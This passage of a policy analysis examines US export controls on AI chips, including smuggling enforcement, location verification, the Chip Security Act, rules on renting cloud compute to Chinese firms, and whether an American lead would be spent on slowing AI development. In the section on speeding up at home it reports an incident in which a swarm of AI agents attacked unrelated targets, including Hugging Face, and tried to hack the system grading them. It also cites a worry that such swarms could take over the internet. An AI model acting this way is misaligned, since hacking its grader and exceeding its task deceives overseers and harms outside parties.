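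Grunewald and Fist also drafted a rule requiring companies to notify BIS when chips change owner or location abroad. The rule resembles an existing one for thermal imaging cameras and would apply to transfers of more than 100 items in any three months. The previous owner would report each item's serial number, new owner and new address by the end of the following month. If a chip later turned up in China, BIS could trace it to the last company that had reported having it. Exporters would bear a small cost, and Grunewald and Fist think BIS could run the database of these reports within its existing budget.

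This is a cheaper version of the 2023 registry, but without inspections BIS would depend on honest reports. A smuggler could claim that chips are still in a Malaysian warehouse, or move them before the report is due. Smugglers could also divide a large order among shell companies to stay below the threshold. The threshold may be higher than it looks, because the draft's export category covers computers that contain controlled chips. If a server with eight chips counts as one item, a company could move 800 chips in three months without reporting them.

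### Intelligence, informants and the BIS budget

American intelligence agencies have long experience with drug trafficking and nuclear smuggling. Grunewald and Fist want the agencies to use it to identify the people, companies and payments behind chip smuggling, and to warn BIS of shipments before they leave. BIS already has a unit that receives intelligence, but its main job is to help review licence applications, which smugglers don't submit. A joint team of BIS investigators and intelligence analysts could focus on smuggling.

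The agencies would have to take staff and attention from other threats to do this, so it could fail simply because chips ranked too low among their priorities. Secret information is also hard to use in court or share with a company. American authorities have already hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to go to China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. The devices can reveal a smuggling route, but only when investigators already suspect the shipment.

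Informants can tell BIS things that shipping records don't contain, such as who really owns a shell company. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to offer informants 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does for reports of financial crime. The SEC program has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Grunewald and Fist would also let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. In 2022, private citizens began about 70 percent of the cases under a similar law against defrauding the government, and those cases brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered.

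Violators' penalties would fund the rewards, so the program should cost taxpayers little, but it depends on violators being able to pay. A bank or a defence contractor has assets in the United States that a court can seize, while a shell company in Malaysia may have nothing left once the chips are gone. Rewards would work best for employees' reports on large companies such as server makers. Slow reviews have weakened other whistleblower programs, and BIS has few people to read the tips.

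For that reason Grunewald and Fist also asked Congress to raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million, as the White House had requested. As of May 2024 the bureau reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. It spent $55 million enforcing all export controls in 2024, while smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three of the cases reporters had uncovered.

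This comparison shows that smugglers can afford considerable effort to avoid detection, but it is inexact. The $55 million also has to cover Russia sanctions and everything else BIS enforces, so BIS is in a worse position than the comparison suggests. However, smugglers keep much of their profit instead of spending it all on evasion. The $140 million is also an estimate, based on reported sales and price premiums.

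Taxpayers would fund the increase, though Grunewald and Fist argue that fines could cover it. By their calculation, BIS would need to collect penalties on only 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, which works out at about $58,000 a chip. They point to the $300 million penalty that BIS imposed on the hard drive maker Seagate in 2023. But many smugglers, unlike Seagate, have no business in the United States to protect. More money also wouldn't remove the legal limits on what BIS can investigate inside China.

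BIS carried out about 1,000 checks on foreign buyers in 2021. To ease the shortage of inspectors, Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023 that nine governments, including those of Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, start checks of their own. In return, Washington could train their officials and offer better trade terms. The 2025 recommendations do not include this proposal.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

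The most debated of the 2025 recommendations is location verification. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds.

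Grunewald and Fist want chip designers to add this feature through a firmware update and set up the servers. BIS could then require foreign owners to prove regularly that their chips were outside China. When a batch of chips stopped passing the test, investigators would know which ones were missing and who had sold them. The designers would pay for most of this. The proposal draws on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which found that a software-only version seemed feasible and fairly cheap, and would work better with a central registry.

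The method detects a missing chip but does not recover it. A smuggler who disconnects the chip from the internet can still use it inside China, and BIS learns only that it has stopped replying. Some legitimate owners may also keep their systems offline for security, so a chip that doesn't reply has not necessarily been smuggled. Accuracy is another problem near the Chinese border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 kilometres from China, and ordinary network delays could make a chip there hard to distinguish from one in China.

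The server also has to verify which chip is replying. Current designs use a secret cryptographic key stored on the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract this key, and they propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

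### Whether the 2025 tools work outside China

When Fist and Grunewald ranked their options in 2023, they preferred tools that could be "location agnostic", because chips might also go to Russia, terrorists or criminals. The registry and inspections meet this standard well because an inspector checks whether the owner still has the chip and doesn't need to know where a missing one went.

Grunewald and Fist emphasize a narrower form of location verification, proof that a chip is not in China. They report that smugglers sent nearly 9,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, but a chip in Moscow could pass a test that only rules out China. Grunewald and Fist also mention "other prohibited markets," so BIS could add Russia to the test. A chip held by a criminal group in Malaysia would still pass because Malaysia is not a prohibited market.

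To catch that group, BIS would have to compare the chip's location with the address its owner had reported. The notification rule would provide the address, so the two tools together could provide much of the 2023 registry's coverage. They would cover only transfers large enough to report, however, and a ping is too imprecise to show that a chip has moved across a city.

The other 2025 recommendations are not limited to China. Grunewald and Fist propose paying informants who report any export violation, and they mention that this would help protect against Russia and Iran. Better checks by sellers, intelligence work and a larger budget could also help against any illegal buyer, if officials chose to use them that way. By 2025 the authors had largely stopped citing terrorists and criminals among their reasons, but most of their tools would still work against such groups when they buy chips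 in bulk.

None of the tools offers much protection against a group that needs only two servers to run an open-weight model. The 2025 notification rule would not cover a purchase of two servers, and an owner who bought them legally and kept them would pass the 2023 inspections.

### CSET's assessment of location verification

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a comparison of ways to find out where exported chips are. They considered physical visits, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and three ways of locating a chip electronically: satellite positioning, analysis of the networks it connects to, and pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

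Only physical visits and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. This weakens the case for the inspections that Fist and Grunewald designed in 2023, which relied on mailing because it was the cheapest option. They called visits the "gold standard", but sending an official to a data centre would cost much more than the $200 they budgeted per chip.

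The CSET researchers also compared the two qualifying methods in more than ten million simulated scenarios. Visits never detected more smuggled chips per dollar than pings. The simulations depend on assumptions about costs and smugglers, but such a consistent result suggests that pings would remain the cheaper method even if some of those assumptions were wrong.

Feldgoise nevertheless said that pings have "serious limitations", and recommended supplementing them with visits, especially to follow up on suspicious results. He expects location verification to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, which would deter some of it, though nobody can know how much. In his view, the purpose of enforcement is to disrupt large smuggling rings, because preventing all smuggling is impossible. That purpose suits the competition rationale, under which small losses are tolerable,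 but is less satisfactory for someone who wants to keep even a thousand chips out of the wrong hands.

### Industry's objections and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. The bipartisan bill, introduced in May 2025, set a six-month deadline for location verification. A revised version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year. That seems achievable, since Avellar sets out several methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that could be in use within about a year. Dorsey (2026) supports the bill in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and notes that developers have demonstrated ping-based checks on H100s.

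In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The demonstration on H100s is stronger evidence that the basic method works, but it does not show that the method would withstand smugglers on a large scale.

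Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds, saying it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" in its chips. Foreign customers may fear that a chip that can prove its location could also report on them or shut down. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, recounts that China's internet regulator made that accusation about the H20 at the end of July 2025. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or similar feature, which leaves companies free to add one. But the passage does answer the charge that the law would force Nvidia to weaken its chips.

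Another objection is that a chip's location may reveal little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This limits what location checks can do about remote use, but they can still help against smuggling, in which the chip itself moves.

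The revised bill also lets the Commerce Department choose among methods, including periodic visits, and requires a method to be reliable only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. The objection is sound, and the same problem would undermine the CNAS inspection formula, which depends on random selection. The department could correct this problem when it writes the detailed rules.

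By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, Faisal reported, but Congress had not yet passed it. That version of the act would let the department choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring. Four days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. If the department accepted ordinary inventory software, it would rely on a kind of tool that CSET found insecure.

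Supporters of location verification often give competition reasons for it. In its May recommendations, CNAS (2026) presented it as a way to keep scarce chips available to authorised users, after warning that each chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and democratic allies. CAIS Action Fund has a safety background, but it argues that the checks would let American companies sell more chips abroad and keep American AI dominant. Tee and Happel instead cite a safety risk, that someone could develop advanced models without authorisation. If better tracking leads governments to approve more exports, as CAIS Action Fund hopes, fewer chips may go missing while many more people gain legal access to them.

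## Renting computing power to China instead of selling chips

Anti-smuggling tools have to locate chips after the seller has handed them over. A cloud company avoids this problem because it keeps its chips and rents out access to them over the internet. Two articles that CNAS posted, in October 2023 and August 2025, described the cloud as a way to gain control that chip bans alone did not provide. The first article's goal was better governance of high-risk AI, and the second's was to preserve America's advantage in chips. By November 2026, US policy was moving against renting, with a new licence requirement that affects much of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

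### What a cloud provider can see and do

A cloud provider has a contract with each customer and can demand proof of identity before opening an account, as banks do under "know your customer" rules, whereas Nvidia may never learn who uses a server it has sold. The provider can also end the service at any time, but nobody in the United States can switch off an H200 chip after it reaches China.

A provider does not have to read a customer's data to notice a very large training run. Such a run keeps thousands of linked chips busy for weeks, and the provider has to track their use to send a bill. From the number of chips and the time, it can estimate the total computation. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider.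 Each B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision common in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for training a model. Running at 40 percent of top speed, Tencent's chips would reach it in:

10²⁶ / (15,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 7.4 million seconds, or about 86 days

This shows the size of a training run but not its purpose. Training a model to write malware could take the same number of chips and the same amount of time as training one to write advertisements.

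In practice, providers make limited use of these abilities. They generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical means. A customer can also use a shell company to hide its identity, disguise its location or divide a training run among several data centres. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, written by a CNAS visiting fellow for Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used banned Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The case became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

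Some CNAS authors wanted the law to require more of cloud providers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argued that providers should be legally required to help regulators check compliance and respond to violations. BIS had already proposed a rule in January 2024 on monitoring cloud customers and reporting large training runs. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, Welch and Fist (2024) traced the proposal to both security and safety concerns, citing a Trump order about foreign hackers and Biden's order on safe AI. In spring 2026, American providers were still not legally required to verify their customers.

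### Two reasons for the same policy

The October 2023 article in Foreign Policy objected that the chip ban was too blunt as well as too leaky. The ban applied to every buyer in China, including companies with harmless commercial uses. A cloud provider can be more selective, serving an online shop while refusing a weapons laboratory. The article also called for a lasting strategy, and its concern with high-risk AI is a safety reason. That December, Fist told Inside AI Policy (2023) that CNAS and others similarly favoured a "surgical" approach with thresholds, while some groups wanted to ban all exports of AI chips and cloud services to China.

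Egan and Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, made the later case in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), a response to Trump's deal with Nvidia over H20 sales to China. They argued that the United States gives up its leverage when it sells a chip, and that renting would bring similar benefits while keeping that leverage. American cloud companies would keep the chips, check customers for links to the Chinese military and cut off access if a threat arose. Every rental renewal would be a chance to negotiate, while a buyer replaces its chips only every three or four years. The American industry would also earn money twice, from selling the chips to cloud companies and from renting them out.

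Egan and Heim's stated goal is for the United States to "permanently maintain its AI chip edge", which is a competition reason. Their concern about military customers could count as either a safety or a competition reason, because it involves a hostile state. But they judge selling chips mainly by its effect on the American lead.

Under the 2023 argument, a provider should stop anyone training a dangerous model, including an American start-up, but has no reason to cut off a harmless Chinese retailer. Under the 2025 argument, Washington might cut off that retailer during a trade dispute, because access is a bargaining tool. The threat works best if Chinese companies depend heavily on rented compute, since losing a small amount would hardly worry them. But someone concerned with safety would rather they had less compute, at least for large training runs.

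### What the customer keeps

A provider that rents out chips keeps control of them, but not of what customers have already made with them. After 86 days, Tencent could download its finished model and run it elsewhere or publish it for anyone to use. If Washington ended the contract on day 87, Tencent could no longer train its next model on those chips, but it would still have the first one. To prevent a dangerous model, the provider would have to refuse the training run or stop it partway, which would require some way to predict what the model would be able to do.

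The competition case for renting is stronger because American companies keep the chips, and Washington could redirect them to American developers in a crisis. But until it does, rented chips add as much to China's available compute as chips it owned would. In the Rhodium Group scenarios, the policy that leaves the United States with the smaller lead in compute includes allowing such rentals. While chips are scarce, renting them to Tencent also leaves fewer for American developers. The rental revenue is then no gain, because an American customer would have paid to rent the same chips.

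Renewals may also provide less leverage than Egan and Heim suggest. Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing capacity planned for Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan. Buyers replace their chips more often than such contracts come up for renewal. Washington could still order an American provider to break a contract, but that would be much more drastic than blocking its renewal.

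Chinese companies also might not accept the kind of renting that gives Washington the most control. Tan thinks they have probably preferred data centres in third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. US law allows those agencies to obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Washington therefore has a reason to want Chinese customers on American servers, but the same law gives those customers a reason to keep their most sensitive work elsewhere.

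Tan also questions how much a single company can do with rented chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, which he considers enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. But the Tencent deal involves more than six times as many chips, and Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

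### Control depends on where the chips are

Renting from a cloud inside China offers almost none of these advantages. As Egan and Sanders argued about the H200 rule, Washington cannot rely on a company such as Alibaba to screen its users, because Chinese law requires the company to assist the military. Alibaba also keeps the chips in its own buildings, so no American company can cut off access to them.

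US officials might not be able to stop a data centre from serving Chinese customers even if it carries an American brand. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, which CNAS posted in May 2023, explains that the big American providers operate in China through local partners, as Chinese rules require, which makes it hard to tell how far US law applies. If no American person or company takes part in a sale, US export rules give officials no further way to block it.

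The same analysis advised against any controls on China's access to cloud services. BIS regarded cloud computing as a service, but its rules covered the movement of goods, software and technology. Officials could have restricted the Americans involved in selling the service, but a foreign provider could have responded by removing Americans from its China sales team. The restrictions would then have hurt mainly American companies, while Chinese customers went elsewhere. CSET also expected controls to be ineffective as long as providers did not have to find out where their customers were.

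The US government has the most practical power over data centres in the United States, where the provider's staff, bank accounts and chips are all within its reach, but BIS has more authority over data centres in third countries. It can attach conditions to the licences under which they receive American chips. Selling a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, so BIS has few means to control who rents the chip.

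For years BIS did not use that authority to restrict rentals. In October 2023 Fist said of the chips, "There are no rules about how they can be accessed" (Alper and Freifeld, 2023, *Biden Eyes Adding AI Chip Curbs to Chinese Companies Abroad*). Buying the chips was already harder. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on the licences that Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries need for advanced chips, and told Quartz (2026) that these requirements dated from 2023. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to receive a restricted chip, but could rent the same chip from a local data centre.

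### The remote access rule of November 2026

The interim final rule closes much of this gap by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

Compute becomes significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H200 that is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to:

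12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

About 760 H200s or 330 B200s would reach the threshold, and the 15,000 B200s in Tencent's deal are about 45 times that number. A company with 760 H200s running at 40 percent of top speed would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ calculations, so the threshold is low enough to cover any data centre that could train a frontier model in a few months. But the same H200s could do about 10²³ calculations in four days, enough for a developer to train an existing model on a large set of distilled answers.

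Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to the combined total of linked data centres that share work as a single system. Spreading a training run over several sites is therefore less likely to avoid the rule. An owner that later switches its chips to Chinese customers also needs a licence once the total passes the threshold, even if it was not involved in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, overseas data centres that serve companies from these countries must also identify their end users.

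A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because the risk of diversion is higher there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft, for example, could receive chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence. But Morrison Foerster mentions the exemption only for the five-country requirement, so Microsoft's supplier would apparently still need a licence if the data centre would provide significant compute to Chinese companies.

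BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS said the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

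### Whether the rule fits the case for renting

*Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*, a CNAS commentary by Michelle Nie Duncan, introduces remote access as a practice of Chinese companies. The rule likewise applies according to where a customer comes from and how much compute it receives, not what it is building. A developer from a country without an arms embargo could train a dangerous model in the same data centre without triggering the remote access requirement. The rule is more "surgical" than a ban on all cloud services, since small Chinese customers fall below the threshold. But for large ones it does not make the distinction between harmless and dangerous uses that the 2023 article called for.

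How closely the rule matches Egan and Heim's proposal for supervised renting depends on how officials use the licences. Officials would come close to it by approving data centres that check their customers, report large training runs and agree to cut off access on request. If they refused nearly every application, the rule would end large-scale renting abroad and the leverage it was supposed to provide.

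The rule also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States, because it covers exports and transfers abroad. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones instead. For someone who favours renting, this could be an improvement, because customers willing to switch would move from Malaysian or Japanese operators to providers that the US government can watch and control. But it would do little to reduce the risk that the Chinese companies train a dangerous model.

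The CNAS visiting fellow who wrote in Issues in Science and Technology would regard such a move as a failure. The fellow agrees with Egan and Heim that cloud companies should verify their customers, but wants the checks to "close the door to China's access to American compute". Both sides argue mainly about competition. Egan and Heim think supervised access would preserve the American lead, while the visiting fellow fears that it could give China the compute it lacks. Neither argument depends on how dangerous models trained on rented compute would be for everyone else.

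### The Remote Access Security Act and industry's objections

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let BIS control remote access directly, including access to chips in American data centres. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS could then require licences for it and punish violations, as it already does for exports. The bill would not itself ban renting. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that it would apply where officials determine that using an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. That wording is broad enough to cover both dangerous capabilities and a shrinking American lead.

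An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The new version had passed only the House when the Associated Press reported on it in mid-November. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three other chip bills to the defence bill, but not this one.

Industry groups and some foreign governments oppose giving Washington such wide power over an international service. Cloud companies would have to pay for most of the customer checks, which could also drive customers away. They would also have to tell risky training runs from ordinary uses such as streaming or data storage. Tan suggests limiting the strictest checks to blacklisted companies and their affiliates, with audits when a customer's use passes a certain level.

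Opponents also warn that data centres in Southeast Asia might buy Chinese chips to avoid American rules. This seems unlikely soon, because China has few advanced chips to export, but it could matter more as Chinese production grows. China could retaliate too. When Washington extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths. China controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, and American weapons makers depend on those magnets.

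Tan adds that Washington can use this threat only once, so using it early would waste it. Officials could restore access in return for a concession, but Chinese companies that had lost their compute would have good reason not to depend on American clouds again.

Morrison Foerster identifies the November rule's threshold and its method of adding up linked data centres as key issues for companies to raise before public comments close on 19 January 2027. It also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". If BIS treats some of those rentals as violations, data centre operators could face penalties for business they had believed was legal.

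## Where the two aims call for different policies

Officials have trouble counting the chips that Chinese developers rent, buy or smuggle. This hinders both aims, because without knowing roughly how many chips China has and who controls them, officials cannot tell how large the American lead is or which laboratories could train a dangerous model. Reducing smuggling also helps both aims. People who disagree about the purpose of the controls can therefore agree on a larger BIS budget, rewards for informants and better checks on buyers. They are less likely to agree on how much smuggling matters or what the United States should do with a lead.

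### Two ways to measure 140,000 smuggled chips

In the median case of the CNAS estimate for 2024, about 140,000 smuggled chips supplied 10 percent of the training capacity that China added that year. Without them, China would have added 90 percent as much. If effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows 8.5 times a year, the smuggled chips are worth:

12 × ln(1 / 0.9) / ln(8.5) ≈ 0.6 months

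By this measure, smuggling brought Chinese developers about 18 days closer to American ones. At the top of the CNAS range, where smuggled chips made up 40 percent of the new capacity, it brought them nearly three months closer. Both estimates are somewhat too high because they exclude the chips China already had.

The test for safety is whether one more laboratory can train a powerful model. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would take to do 10²⁶ calculations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

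| H100s in one cluster | Time for 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|
| 500 | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 10 months |
| 140,000 | 3 weeks |

Fist and Grunewald's 2023 limit of tens or hundreds of smuggled chips a year would have kept a laboratory near the first row. The estimated number of chips smuggled in 2024 was enough to build 14 clusters of 10,000, though nobody knows how many ended up in the same cluster.

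Partial success also has a different value under each measure. If better enforcement had stopped half of the smuggling, it would have recovered about half of the 18 days. But the other 70,000 chips could still have filled seven clusters, so a laboratory with money and connections might have obtained one anyway. Most of the safety benefit comes once enforcement makes it hard for anyone to gather thousands of chips in one place. Investigators could achieve that by breaking up the few rings that supply whole clusters, without much reducing the total number of chips smuggled.

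In 2025 Grunewald and Fist judged the importance of smuggling by its share of China's new compute, which is the measure relevant to competition. They did not repeat the 2023 limit.

### Staying ahead by speeding up at home

A country can keep its lead in compute without denying its rival any chips. Smuggling made China's new capacity about 11 percent larger, and American compute grows by that much in five weeks if it triples each year. American companies could therefore have offset the effect on the ratio of American to Chinese compute by building their data centres five weeks sooner. But China would still have had enough smuggled chips for 14 clusters, and the next American models would have arrived earlier.

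Developing American models sooner is a safety concern because they are the most capable in the world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Limits on China's chips do not prevent such an accident in an American laboratory, and a faster American programme could make one happen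 sooner.

CNAS authors mostly treat a larger lead as good in itself. According to CNAS's summary of *MATCHing Policy to Strategy*, Egan and Michelle Nie call limits on chips and chipmaking equipment vital to "maintain and extend" the lead of the United States and its allies. Another CNAS commentary, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, recommends going "on offense against China's AI developers" both to reduce the risks of Chinese models and to keep America's edge. The subtitle of Egan, Michaels and Withers's (2025) report on AI risks, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, is *Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership*, which presents managing those risks as a way to lead. These authors put competition first, or at least assume that safety and competition call for the same policies.

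Jacob Stokes, deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program, is more doubtful about what a lead would bring. His *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) imagines a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. The country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which Stokes thinks could sometimes prove unworkable. He considers five ways AGI could shift the balance of power between the United States and China. One is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, a safety danger that he includes for its effect on the rivalry.

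None of Stokes's nine recommendations would have American developers slow down, and one clearly puts competition ahead of safety. He wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. A successful theft would restore the balance between the two countries, but it would also give a second government a technology that might escape control.

Other critics question how urgent it is to keep the lead. A Brookings commentary argues that if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is not imminent, Trump may have been right to loosen the controls. Officials would then have to weigh the advantage from the controls against harm to other American interests, such as dominance of the world market. The commentary cites work by James Lewis of CSIS on earlier controls that backfired. The premise that superintelligence is not imminent looks weaker after the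 acceleration that Amodei describes. The objection also applies more to the competition case for controls than to the case based on misuse, because a model can help criminals break into a hospital's computers long before anyone builds superintelligence.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei wants to use the lead to make AI safer. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

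1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because companies that coordinate could face legal problems.
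3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to verification.

He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used the time to make models safer. He considers this a better moment to slow down than 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them.

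Amodei's argument for a slowdown depends on slowing China too, because China could overtake the democracies if they slowed down alone. The Chinese news site Guancha cites a Reuters report that he wants democracies to slow down only as much as they can while American companies stay ahead (*AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国*, 2026). Chip controls let democracies slow down further without losing that lead. Stan quotes him asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Amodei also wants action against smuggling, remote access and distillation.

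He had made a similar argument in an interview with ChinaTalk. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety. He added that the plan "may be futile".

The size of a lead limits how long developers can delay progress out of caution without falling behind. Suppose Chinese developers are ten months behind and continue at full speed. American developers could stop for ten months, or work at half speed for twenty, before losing the lead. Either choice would delay their progress by ten months. Remler's *Red Lines* puts the actual lead over the past two years at about 3 to 12 months, so Amodei's extra year or two would use up all of it. Using a quarter of it, as in his interview, would allow a delay of between three weeks and three months.

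Anthropic hopes for a larger lead. In its scenario, as described by The Decoder, the US government closes loopholes in chip and cloud controls and acts against distillation, and American models lead by 12 to 24 months. By the same rough conversion from compute to time, a 24-month lead would require about 72 times China's compute (8.5²). The highest ratio in Rhodium Group's scenarios is 17, in 2030. Less distillation would add to the lead, but the upper end of Anthropic's range looks optimistic.

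The United States could slow down for longer if China also slowed. If China's compute stopped growing while its methods kept improving at the rate Egan cites, Chinese developers would advance at about half the current American rate, and American developers could halve their pace indefinitely and stay ahead. If China's compute instead doubled each year, Chinese developers would advance at about four-fifths of the American rate, and American developers could slow by only a fifth. Chinese developers would also have less to distil if American models improved more slowly. The controls could therefore allow a useful slowdown, but probably a modest one while Chinese chip production grows.

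### Whether the lead would go to caution

It is less clear that American companies would use their lead this way. The United States has had chip controls and a lead for several years, and Amodei himself says its companies have recently sped up. Some evidence supports him. Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators, and Guancha reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all agreed that AI development needs some slowing or oversight.

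President Trump disagreed the day after the essay appeared. He opposed slowing down because the United States was ahead of China and, in his view, whoever wins in AI wins. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, said that companies that were worried about their models could simply slow down themselves. Fortune gives the usual reply that a company acting alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The labs therefore want government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once.

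In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei may be sincere, but investors who expect such growth will press the company to use its lead to develop new products.

The law might not require caution either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei asked Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists among Amodei's other proposals a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. The three bills are close to becoming law, but the speed limit remains a proposal. The bills would help widen the American lead without requiring any company to use that lead to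 improve safety.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Politicians may disagree whatever the size of the lead, because they can argue that a small lead makes slowing down too risky and that a large one shows going fast is working. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a full pause only if it were global and verifiable and included China.

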